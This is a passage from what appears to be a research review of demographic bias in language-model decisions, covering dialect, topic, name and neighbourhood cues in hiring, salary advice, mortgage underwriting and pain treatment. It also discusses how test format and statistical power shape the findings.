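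A regression then separated the effects of the race the cue was meant to signal, the race the model guessed, and the grade level. The grade level had a significant effect in all nine combinations of model and advice. The guessed race had a significant effect in seven, and in those seven its effect was larger than that of the intended race. When GPT-5.2 guessed that a user was Black, it recommended a salary $1,239 higher than when it guessed White. The other two models also recommended more, by $427 and $339. Each additional grade level lowered GPT-5.2's recommendation by $254 but raised OLMo 2's by $400.

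This fits the idea that models favour people they recognise as Black but may still penalise AAE. However, the researchers couldn't assign the model's guesses at random. Explicit labels produced many of the correct guesses, so the apparent effect of guessing "Black" may partly be the effect of the label itself. A model's answer when asked about race is also weak evidence of what influenced its advice.

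OLMo 2 gives the clearest sign that a model can respond to a dialect without identifying the writer's race. It never guessed that the writers of AAE were Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, with ratios of Black to White outcomes between 0.92 and 1.08. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, found a similar separation in Gemma-2-9B. Switching off selected internal features reduced the model's race and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising groups from names. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that fails to identify a group will treat it equally.

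### Topics that stand in for groups

The subject of a conversation can also affect a model's advice. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) found this in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* by placing real conversations before questions about salary, health, law, benefits and politics. The significant gaps in recommended salary between the most different groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571, while recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

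Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommended salaries, and conversations about budgets or job searches to lower ones. For Gemma 3 12B, the researchers compared pairs of users who did or didn't share a group and a topic:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Discussing different topics added more than $170 to the average difference between two users, while belonging to different groups added at most $14. Users from the same group who discussed the same topic still differed by a large amount, which must come from something else.

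The models were also poor at inferring users' attributes. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, inferred only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency, better than if it had always guessed the most common category.

Different groups tend to talk about different topics. Younger users talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. A model can therefore treat a group differently without identifying anyone as a member of it. Topic explained only part of the difference, since including it in the analysis reduced the influence of group membership by a median of about 14%.

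### The name or the description

Keita and colleagues measured how much of a gender gap came from a person's name and how much from the surrounding words. They took 2,484 résumés from an anonymised public collection and made twelve versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups.

The researchers told the five models to consider the whole profile, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The salary gap in favour of the male version ranged from $756 to $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the average salary for the female version. The gap favoured the male version for every racial group and under all 48 ways the researchers analysed the data.

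But the female versions also used terms such as "empathetic" and "people manager", while the male versions used "decisive" and "technical lead". Keita and colleagues chose stereotypical wording because people often describe women and men this way. A model could have responded to that wording alone, regardless of gender.

To separate the two, they took 300 of the résumés and added crossed versions, giving a man's name the female-coded wording and a woman's name the male-coded wording. Write MM for the salary with a man's name and male-coded wording, MF for a man's name with female-coded wording, and FM and FF for the corresponding versions with a woman's name. A man's name here includes the honorific and pronouns. The two effects are

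name effect = ½[(MM − FM) + (MF − FF)]

wording effect = ½[(MM − MF) + (FM − FF)]

The two effects add up to MM − FF, the entire gap between the original male and female versions. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the average salary for the original female version, with "n.s." for effects that aren't significant.

| Model | Role | Name, honorific and pronouns | Wording | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
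| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | −0.41, n.s. | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama | Recruiter | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | Recruiter | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | HR expert | −0.19, n.s. | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek | HR expert | 0.45, n.s. | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Llama | HR expert | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | HR expert | 0.47, n.s. | 2.85 | 3.32 |

In the four cases where the name had a significant effect, it accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. The wording raised the estimate in all eight cases. The shares are imprecise because there were only 300 résumés, but they rule out the gap coming entirely from the name or entirely from the wording. For GPT-4o-mini, there was no sign that a man's name raised the salary.

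The study can't separate race from wording in the same way. Each group had its own sentence about affiliations and, for some groups, a language, so that sentence may explain any racial gap. The labels were also unreliable for some groups. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the candidates' groups, the models recognised at least 98.5% of the Black versions but only 8% of the White ones, mostly because they declined to guess.

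### Résumés without names

An employer might try to avoid the problem by removing names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, using 100 résumés without names, based on job advertisements in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One version might mention Mandarin and building computers, another Malay and baking. They gave the resulting 4,000 variants to 18 models.

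The models compared each variant with the same résumé without the added section, and also scored every résumé separately. In the comparisons, a model's most favoured group had a win rate averaging 6.5 percentage points higher than its least favoured group's. Chinese men had the best average rank in both formats. Indian candidates ranked lowest in the comparisons and Malay women in the scores. The models agreed moderately to strongly on the order of the eight groups, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance.

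Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a hobby may be relevant to the job, since someone in a robotics club may be good at solving problems. Two of their results suggest that relevance to the job doesn't fully explain the models' choices. The groups ranked in a similar order for male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced jobs. When only the stated language differed, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models tested, although none of the advertisements required a particular language. Mandarin may still be useful to an employer in Singapore that doesn't ask for it, so this result could partly reflect a judgement about skills.

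Tan and colleagues also tried to find out which details revealed a person's group. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone. Languages didn't help it identify gender, but its accuracy score for gender (from 0 to 1) rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 with activities added, and to 0.98 with volunteering and hobbies as well. Because the researchers always removed languages last, they couldn't tell whether the other details would reveal ethnicity without languages.

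Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found that models can often infer an applicant's background even when the résumé's language field doesn't reveal it. They made 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. Nine open models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time from descriptions of community work, activities and interests. The models were always right when the clues were obvious, but with the faintest clues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models.

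Recognising a background didn't lead to a clear penalty, however. When the models scored the résumés, any overall difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. Chen and Xiao used different models and studied a different country's labour market, so their result doesn't refute Tan and colleagues'. But it does show that a model can recognise a candidate's group from a résumé and still give almost the same score, so researchers need to measure decisions separately from recognition.

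Removing names may not hide gender in a model-written résumé. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), models from three families wrote résumés in German. After anonymisation, the gender-neutral word "Fachkraft" (specialist) still distinguished the résumés written for women. Ethnicity was much harder to recover.

### Qualifications and proxies

All these experiments hold qualifications constant. In a real pool of applicants, education and experience differ between groups, and an employer may have good reason to consider them. Under US employment law, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, but an employer can defend it by showing that the criteria relate to the job and serve a business need.

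Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to measure the acceptable and unacceptable parts of a gap separately. They used US population statistics to generate 60,884 résumés for five occupations, so that education, experience, names and home states varied with race, gender and age roughly as they do among real workers. They then divided the effect of gender or race on a model's score into three parts:

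total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Qualifications here mean education and years of experience. The proxies are the person's name and state, and the researchers call the path through them "redlining", after the practice of denying people loans based on their neighbourhood. The effect of a degree may depend on the person's name, so they calculate each path's effect twice, once with the other set of details as it would be for women and once as it would be for men, and average the results.

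They examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute:

| Pattern | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé didn't show the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancelled out | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

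The six cases of cancellation are the strongest argument for the method, because average scores alone would have hidden them. The method also shows that a gap often has more than one source.

The 49 direct effects are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models inferred gender or race from details such as names and then used it. But an effect that passes through a name should count as a proxy effect under their own definition. They wrote the résumés solely from the recorded details, so a text résumé should leave almost no route for a direct effect. One possible explanation is that they combined rare categories into larger groups for the analysis, which may have discarded some of what a name reveals. First names are particularly difficult because the method needs men and women with comparable names, and few first names are common among both.

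The researchers also stress that deciding which path is unfair is a normative choice. An auditor could object to counting education as legitimate if the job doesn't require a degree, or if one group had less chance to get one. Moving education to the list of proxies would change the audit's conclusion without changing any of the model's scores.

### Artefact or mechanism

A critic of these tests could say that anything a cue conveys besides the group is an artefact, which researchers should remove before they draw conclusions about race or gender. OLMo 2 is the strongest case for this view. If it changes its advice because of a user's grammar, without identifying the user as Black, it would probably do the same for a White user who wrote that way. Calling this an effect of race would misidentify the cause, and training the model on examples about named groups might not fix it. There is also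 no single "effect of race" on a model's advice if the gap favours Black users under one cue and White users under another.

The opposing view is that discrimination works through these bundled signals. Every real applicant has a name, an educational background and a way of writing, so a test that removes everything associated with a group may describe the treatment of an applicant who doesn't exist. Someone who loses an interview for writing in African American English has lost it whether or not the model guessed their race, and if Black applicants use it more often, they will lose more interviews this way. The US legal rule on neutral practices likewise concerns the effect on the group and doesn't require the decision-maker to have noticed anyone's race.

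Simple arithmetic shows how both arguments can be right about the same model. Suppose a model lowers the acceptance rate by 10 percentage points for any application with a certain feature, which appears in 30% of applications from one group and 5% from another. If nothing else differs, the gap between the groups is

10 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 2.5 percentage points

The first argument is about what causes the 10-point penalty, and the second is about whom it affects. A paired test measures only the penalty, so researchers also need to know how often each group uses the feature to estimate the gap between groups. The penalty for one feature is weak evidence of the penalty for another.

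An explicit label comes closest to isolating the group from other signals, and it can affect a model's decisions on its own. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* traced the gaps in six small open models mainly to the stated gender or race. But the experiment didn't include names or dialects, so it can't show which cue would matter most in a real application.

Even if bias works through signals, a model's response to a signal is not always bias, because some signals carry information an employer may legitimately use. Keita and colleagues' phrases "technical lead" and "people manager" could describe two different jobs, in which case different salaries might be reasonable. If they are only the words people tend to use for men and women who do the same work, the wording effect indirectly creates a gender pay gap.

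## Lending, medical and other decisions

In hiring tests, most recent models slightly favour Black applicants. In mortgage tests, however, several models have recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants, or for people buying in areas with many minority residents. In a large test of pain treatment, models showed almost no difference between groups. These experiments also used different models, cues and cases, so the type of decision is only one possible reason their results differ.

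### Race on a mortgage application

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave models real US loan applications and changed only the applicant's stated race and credit score. They expanded the study in an August 2025 version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They made six versions of each of 1,000 applications, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores. Each model approved or denied each application and gave an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

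The table shows how many White applicants each model approved, how much less often it approved Black applicants, and how much more interest it recommended for them. Both gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | White applicants approved | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 74% | 31.9 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 (2024) | 90% | 8.3 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | −0.3, n.s. | 0.09 |
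| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 9.8 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | none | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 0.3, n.s. | 0.24 |

All eight interest rate gaps are significant. Llama 3 8B approved everyone but recommended higher rates for Black applicants, so a test of approvals alone would have missed the difference. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for almost every White applicant but for only 74% of Black applicants, even after up to ten attempts. Its approval gap leaves out those refusals, which are also a difference in treatment.

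*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* studied real lenders and found that applicants' financial risk explains most of the racial difference in denial rates. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remains, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least part of it.

Bowen and colleagues calculate that a Black applicant would need a credit score about 120 points higher than a White applicant's to have the same chance of approval from GPT-4 Turbo. This figure is large partly because credit scores had little effect on that model's approvals. Lowering the score by 61 points, or one standard deviation, reduced the approval rate by only 4.3 percentage points. Credit scores affected the model's interest rates much more, and a Black applicant would need a score about 30 points higher to get the same rate. Averaged across models, the required differences are about 52 points for approvals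 and 22 for interest rates.

### Weaker applications and weaker cues

The racial gap was larger for applicants with lower credit scores. These are the estimates for GPT-4 Turbo, in percentage points:

| Credit score | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| 654 | 13.3 | 0.47 |
| 715 | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| 776 | 3.7 | 0.24 |

The approval gap probably doesn't shrink at high scores only because almost everyone gets approved. Bowen and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed approvals on the odds scale, and interest rates have no such ceiling. The gap also grew when applicants had more debt relative to their income or were borrowing more of the property's value. The pattern was weaker or absent in some other models, including the 2023 version of GPT-4.

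Bowen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be intersectional. A credit score isn't a social group, but an auditor who tested only strong applications would underestimate the gap for people whose loans are in doubt.

Indirect cues had much smaller effects. When names replaced the race label, GPT-4 Turbo approved applicants with Black names 1.3 percentage points less often and recommended interest rates 0.10 percentage points higher. Bowen and colleagues also compared the cities with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents in each state. The approval gap was not significant, and the interest rate gap was 0.06 percentage points. In this test, overt bias was several times larger than covert bias, whereas in the original dialect experiments, hostile judgements appeared mainly when the text did not name the group.

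Bowen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 approved loans with the borrowers' real credit scores and races. Without information about race, the model recommended interest rates that did not differ significantly between Black borrowers and others of similar risk. When race was included, it recommended rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers. Bowen and colleagues argue that this would not even maximise a lender's profit, because Black borrowers were no more likely to fall behind on payments. The evidence on late payments is thin, however. The published averages imply that the sample included only about 56 Black borrowers, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their late-payment rate runs from about 7 percentage points lower to 9 points higher.

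### The neighbourhood as a cue

Lenders are unlikely to show a model an applicant's race, but they know where the property is. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested location as a cue to race, using 8,373 real applications from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Every application came from a census tract, a small area defined for the US census, with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The researchers made a second version of each application by replacing the tract's figures with those of a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income, leaving the applicant's own finances unchanged. Four small open models judged both versions under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

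Without any instruction about bias, three of the four models denied the minority-tract version more often. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 8.8 for a version of Llama trained further on finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B. These averages count each of 15 combinations of state and group equally, although one has 44 applications and another 1,690. Weighting by the number of applications lowers Llama 3.1's gap to about 10.4 points. The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied 54.7% of minority-tract versions and 34.0% of White-tract versions.

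The study reports larger gaps for Black and Hispanic tracts than for Asian ones, but the models couldn't tell which group a tract belonged to. The prompt described the tract only by its percentage of minority residents and its income relative to the metropolitan area, and named neither the minority nor the state. Differences between the groups must therefore come from those percentages or from the applicants' finances. The study counted a tract as Asian at 30% Asian residents but required 50% for the other two groups, so Asian tracts may have had lower minority percentages.

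The size of the gaps may not carry over to ordinary lending. Real lenders had denied every application, so the sample contains no successful applicants. The prompts also lacked credit scores, savings and employment history, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues used a chat format that the models had not been trained on, and they did not test the larger commercial models that a lender would be more likely to use.

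### Reasons for denial

US lenders must give specific reasons when they deny a loan. Applicants need these reasons to decide what to fix before applying again and to challenge mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues asked the models to choose from nine standard reasons, such as credit history, collateral and "Other". They then compared the reasons a model chose when it had denied both versions of an application.

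Mistral's reasons for denial could differ by tract even when its denial rates were equal. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it denied 20.9% of both versions, but it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for denying the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the White-tract version. It chose "Other" in 51.3% of the minority-tract denials and 7.7% of the White-tract ones, or about 40 and 6 of 78 applications. That sample is small, but Mistral used "Other" significantly more often for minority tracts in 11 of the 15 combinations. An applicant can't do much with "Other" as a reason, and a regulator can't check it against the file.

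Other models gave specific reasons that the application didn't support. The finance-trained Llama cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for Black tracts in Georgia and in 45.9% for the matched White tracts, although the prompt contained no credit history. An applicant given this reason could spend months repairing a credit record that played no part in the application. Llama 3.1 cited collateral more often for minority tracts in 13 of the 15 combinations, although the loan was the same share of the property's value in both versions. It may have treated the neighbourhood as a sign of what the property would be worth, as lenders did when they redlined neighbourhoods.

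Agarwal and colleagues describe these differences as disparities in the models' reasoning. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, so it is safer to treat them as a second outcome, which can itself harm the applicant.

They also compared the models' reasons with those of the original lenders, dividing the number of reasons on both lists by the number on at least one. If a lender cited debt and collateral and a model cited debt, credit history and cash, the result would be 1/4, or 0.25. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. For three models, they were slightly lower in the minority-tract versions, which suggests that most of the extra reasons were not the lender's.

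### What instructions against bias did

In the earlier mortgage study, Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", which eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. In a later version of the study, they also told the model to comply with fair lending law. This removed about 70% of the approval gap but only 30% of the interest rate gap.

Agarwal and colleagues had less success with three separate instructions. They told the model to ignore the neighbourhood figures, to obey the law and not discriminate, or to act as a fair lending examiner. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

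| Model | No instruction | Ignore neighbourhood | Don't discriminate | Act as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Finance-trained Llama | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such instructions are unreliable and push models towards the vague reason "Other", but their results support this for only two of the three instructions. Without an instruction, models chose "Other" significantly more often for minority tracts in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. That number rose to 35 with the general instruction not to discriminate and to 29 with the examiner role, but fell to 15 when the models were told to ignore the neighbourhood. The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood also halved the number of combinations in which minority-tract applicants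 received significantly more reasons, from 47 to 23. Its drawback was that Llama 3.1 began citing credit history more often for minority tracts.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The instruction "use no bias" may be enough when the application states the applicant's race, but a model may not connect such a general instruction with a neighbourhood statistic. GPT-4 Turbo is also much more capable than the four models in the later study. Bowen and colleagues didn't report testing their instruction with names or cities, which would have helped to separate these explanations. A lender could also delete the minority percentage from the prompt, though the city experiment suggests an address might still have a small effect.

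### Pain treatment

Doctors in the US undertreat pain in minority patients compared with White patients, and a model could learn this from medical text. An early test, Q-Pain, found that treatment decisions by GPT-2 and GPT-3 differed between combinations of race and gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested 17 much newer models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, on Q-Pain's 50 cases and six new ones. Not all the models received the Q-Pain cases. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, with a label or a name indicating the patient's race and sex. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment.

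None of the 1,386 comparisons with White men remained significant after correction across the whole study. On the Q-Pain cases, the data rule out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point.

Six differences did remain significant under a weaker correction applied within each model. All six favoured Black patients and appeared when the prompt stated the patient's race and sex. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids about 10 percentage points more often to both Black men and Black women than to White men. gpt-oss-120b and Beam rated Black women's pain 0.16 and 0.17 points higher, respectively, than White men's.

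The study compared each group only with White men and did not test for interactions, so the separate effects of sex and race could explain the last two results without any effect specific to Black women.

The evidence of equal treatment is weaker for opioids than for pain ratings. Nine of the 17 model set-ups tested on the Q-Pain cases offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered one more often to any other group. In all 50 cases, the clinician recommended offering a low dose, so the test can't show whether models withhold opioids unequally when the decision is difficult.

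A pilot test shows how easily such an audit can miss a bias. When the case included the patient's own pain rating, two of the four models copied it every time and the other two usually did. The models showed almost no difference between groups because they weren't assessing the patient. The researchers removed the rating from the main test.

The result doesn't extend to all medical decisions. The same paper describes an earlier audit of emergency triage in which changing the patient's gender altered 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions in five commercial models, though some of those changes may be random variation. In another triage audit, a history of homelessness or psychiatric illness led to harmful changes in priority, but race did not.

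### Salary advice

A model can also disadvantage people through the advice it gives them. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2025) asked four versions of ChatGPT what salary to propose for a recent graduate joining Google. They sent each version 98,800 prompts, varying the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject. The graduate asked for advice in half the prompts and the employer in the other half. The study did not test race.

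The table shows how much more, on average, the models recommended for "he" than for "she". "n.s." means not significant at the researchers' strict threshold of 0.05%.

| Model | Graduate asks | Employer asks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | $847 | $331, n.s. |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | $783 | −$339, n.s. |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $1,324 | $132, n.s. |
| GPT-4o | $809 | −$551, n.s. |

All four versions advised women to ask for slightly less than men, by roughly 1% of the salary. The gap disappeared or reversed when the employer asked, and the two negative figures would be significant at the 5% level. But the graduates' and employers' questions also indicated gender differently. Graduates stated their pronouns in a separate sentence, while employers wrote "he" or "she" when describing the candidate.

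In some model versions, stating pronouns at all mattered more than the gender they conveyed. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 recommended $2,335 more for women who stated their pronouns than for graduates who didn't, about three times the gap between men and women. Who asked mattered far more, with GPT-4 Turbo recommending an average of $22,907 more when the graduate asked than when the employer did.

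### Why results don't transfer

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested 70 types of decision in the same way, which can show whether bias depends on the decision. It found mostly favourable treatment of women and minorities. The mortgage results show why this pattern may not hold for a particular use, since an average advantage across 70 decisions could include a penalty in some of them.

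The experiments on lending, pain and salaries differ in several ways at once:

| Decision | Cue | How borderline the cases were | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, Bowen and colleagues | Stated race | Models approved 74–100% of White applicants | Fewer approvals for Black applicants in five of eight models |
| Mortgage, Agarwal and colleagues | Neighbourhood figures | Real lenders had denied all of them | More denials for minority tracts in three of four models |
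| Pain treatment | Stated race and sex, or name | Most models nearly always offered an opioid | Almost no difference |
| Salary advice | Pronouns | No cut-off, only an amount | Slightly less for women when the graduate asked |

The stakes of a decision don't predict whether tests will show bias. Loans and pain relief both matter greatly to the person concerned, but only the mortgage tests showed consistent penalties. In the dialect experiments, models' judgements differed by dialect even over death sentences. Past discrimination doesn't predict bias in the tests either, because researchers have documented unequal treatment by both lenders and doctors.

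The size of a gap in approval rates depends partly on how many applicants are near the approval cut-off. Suppose a cue lowers every applicant's score by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the model approves anyone above the cut-off. Only applicants up to 2 points above it lose their approval. The gap is 1 percentage point if they make up 1% of the sample and 10 percentage points if they make up 10%, even though the cue has the same effect on scores. This could explain some of the difference between mortgage approvals and opioid offers, but not the near-equal pain ratings, which have no cut-off.

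The size of the gap also depends on how race is indicated. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was more than six times as large when race was stated as when it was implied by a name. This may help explain why Vohra and Ravikiran, who used only names, found no significant gaps in lending or medical triage after correction.

GPT-3.5 favoured White applicants by 2.1 points in the hiring test of Gao and colleagues and by 31.9 points in the mortgage test. The type of decision may not explain this gap, because the tests differed in other ways. The hiring test used names, while the mortgage test stated the applicant's race. The model accepted 91% of candidates in the hiring test and 58% in the mortgage test, and the tests may have used different versions of it. To isolate the effect of the decision, researchers would have to give one version of a model the same cue in both tasks, with cases chosen so that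 it accepts about the same share of people in each.

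## How much the result depends on the form of the test

The form of a test can change its result even when the model, the cue and the type of decision stay the same. A researcher chooses whether the model judges people one at a time or side by side, who comes first, how to word the request and how much surrounding detail to include. Some of these choices also make the test easier for a model to recognise as a test.

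### Rating and ranking

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) argues that differences in test format explain much of the disagreement among earlier studies. Lukk wrote 75 short requests for help with rent, medical bills or education costs, using 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns as a guide. Lukk then added names to signal each combination of four races and two genders, which produced 600 versions. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated the requests one at a time from 1 to 5. They also ranked small groups of requests and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each group.

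The table compares each group with White claimants, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A minus sign means that the group did worse.

| Group | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | no detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

Lukk's conclusion that the format changes the direction of bias clearly holds only for Asian claimants, who went from an advantage to a disadvantage. The ranking interval for Hispanic claimants includes zero, and Black claimants lost their advantage without falling behind. The gaps are also small. A gap of 0.067 positions amounts to losing one place in about one ranking out of fifteen.

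The presentation of the requests had a larger effect when models divided money. When the requests in a group differed only in the names, the typical model always gave every claimant the same amount. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving the claimants different stories, balanced so that their effects cancelled out across the groups. With these stories, the typical model split the money equally in only 2% of the groups that compared races. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the average gender gap from $25 to $102.

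These averages use the size of each model's gap but not its direction, so chance differences between models can't cancel out. Chance also has more influence when the amounts vary from story to story. Some of the increase would therefore appear even if the models ignored the names. The reason for needing help mattered far more than the name. Claimants with an external cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had led to the problem.

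### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used Lukk's 40 names and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the ranking task, they showed four applications of different quality together and balanced the names across them to disguise the comparison, much as Lukk had.

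Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test before collecting data: whether the gap between Black and White job applicants reverses between rating and ranking. The gap did not reverse. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four pairs of groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men). None remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

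Even so, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending. The lending interval runs from 0.016 to 0.074, which implies a p-value of about 0.2%. That would be significant in a single test, but the smallest of 36 p-values has to be below about 0.14% to survive the correction by itself. Both gaps are in the same direction as Lukk's and the slight preference for Black names that Gao and colleagues found in most recent models.

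The ranking results aren't a direct test of Lukk's either, because Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Without ties, even a slight preference can decide the order. When they ran Lukk's original requests on their own five models, both gaps were in the same direction as before, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may depend on forced ordering, on something particular to requests for charity, or on chance.

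### How large a gap the study could have missed

An equivalence test shows whether a result that isn't significant is good evidence of equal treatment. The researcher first sets a margin, the gap that the study aims to rule out, and then computes a 90% confidence interval for the measured gap. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the data exclude gaps that large in either direction.

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. Their first 150 groups of job applications gave too wide an interval for rankings, so they added 600 more. They disclose that they decided to do so after seeing the first result. Together, the 750 groups gave a gap between Black and White applicants of 0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027, so the interval is

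0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to 0.052

This lies within 0.067 of zero on both sides. The rating gap in hiring also passed, but narrowly, with an interval that reaches 0.084.

The ranking test is weaker than the overall conclusion suggests, because its margin of 0.067 comes from the penalty that Lukk found for Asian claimants, while the test compares Black and White applicants. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The test rules out a penalty of that size for Black job applicants. For Asian job applicants, the difference between the rating and ranking gaps could be anywhere from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations, so a reversal is still possible.

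In lending and triage, the ranking data can't exclude such a penalty even for Black applicants. A study's detection limit is the smallest true gap that it would have an 80% chance of finding significant. It is roughly

detection limit = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors needed for significance, and adding 0.84 gives an estimate a four-in-five chance of exceeding that threshold. The limits for ranking were 0.132 positions in lending, about twice the margin, and 0.232 in triage, about three and a half times the margin.

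Vohra and Ravikiran also planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted gaps, but the analysis couldn't distinguish the two smaller gaps from zero. The dispute is about gaps of those sizes, so the planted gaps support the null result less than the equivalence tests do. The planted gaps also test only the statistical analysis. If a model didn't associate the names with race, the study would find no gap however well the analysis worked, and Vohra and Ravikiran didn't measure what the models inferred from the names.

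The study is also limited because it used names as the only cue and based its 40,726 requests largely on twelve profiles per field. Four of the five models ran with reasoning switched off, and Gemini ran at the lowest setting available. When two models ran with reasoning switched on, their average rating advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. This was a small exploratory test, but it suggests that the results may differ when models can reason.

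### Changes in size and direction

Other studies have found that side-by-side comparison makes a gap larger without reversing it, as it did for most dialect ratings. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) had 22 models choose between two résumés for the same job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model significantly favoured women. When the models scored the same résumés one at a time from 1 to 10, women still scored higher on average, but the gap was small (d = 0.09) and not significant for any single model.

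In the Singapore experiment by Tan and colleagues, the format reversed the gender gap for some groups. When models scored résumés separately, those with hobbies and activities typical of men ranked higher in all four ethnic groups. When models compared each résumé with a neutral version, the male-typed résumés still ranked higher for Chinese and Caucasian candidates but lower for Malay and Indian ones. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups was about the same size in both formats, so that measure alone would not have shown the reversal.

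The result can also depend on which of a model's answers the researcher analyses. Keita and colleagues found a male advantage in salary estimates, but in the lists of recommended jobs they found only a slight tilt towards management for men.

### The order of candidates

In Rozado's experiment, the order of the candidates affected the models' choices more than gender did. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly favoured the first candidate, and one favoured the second.

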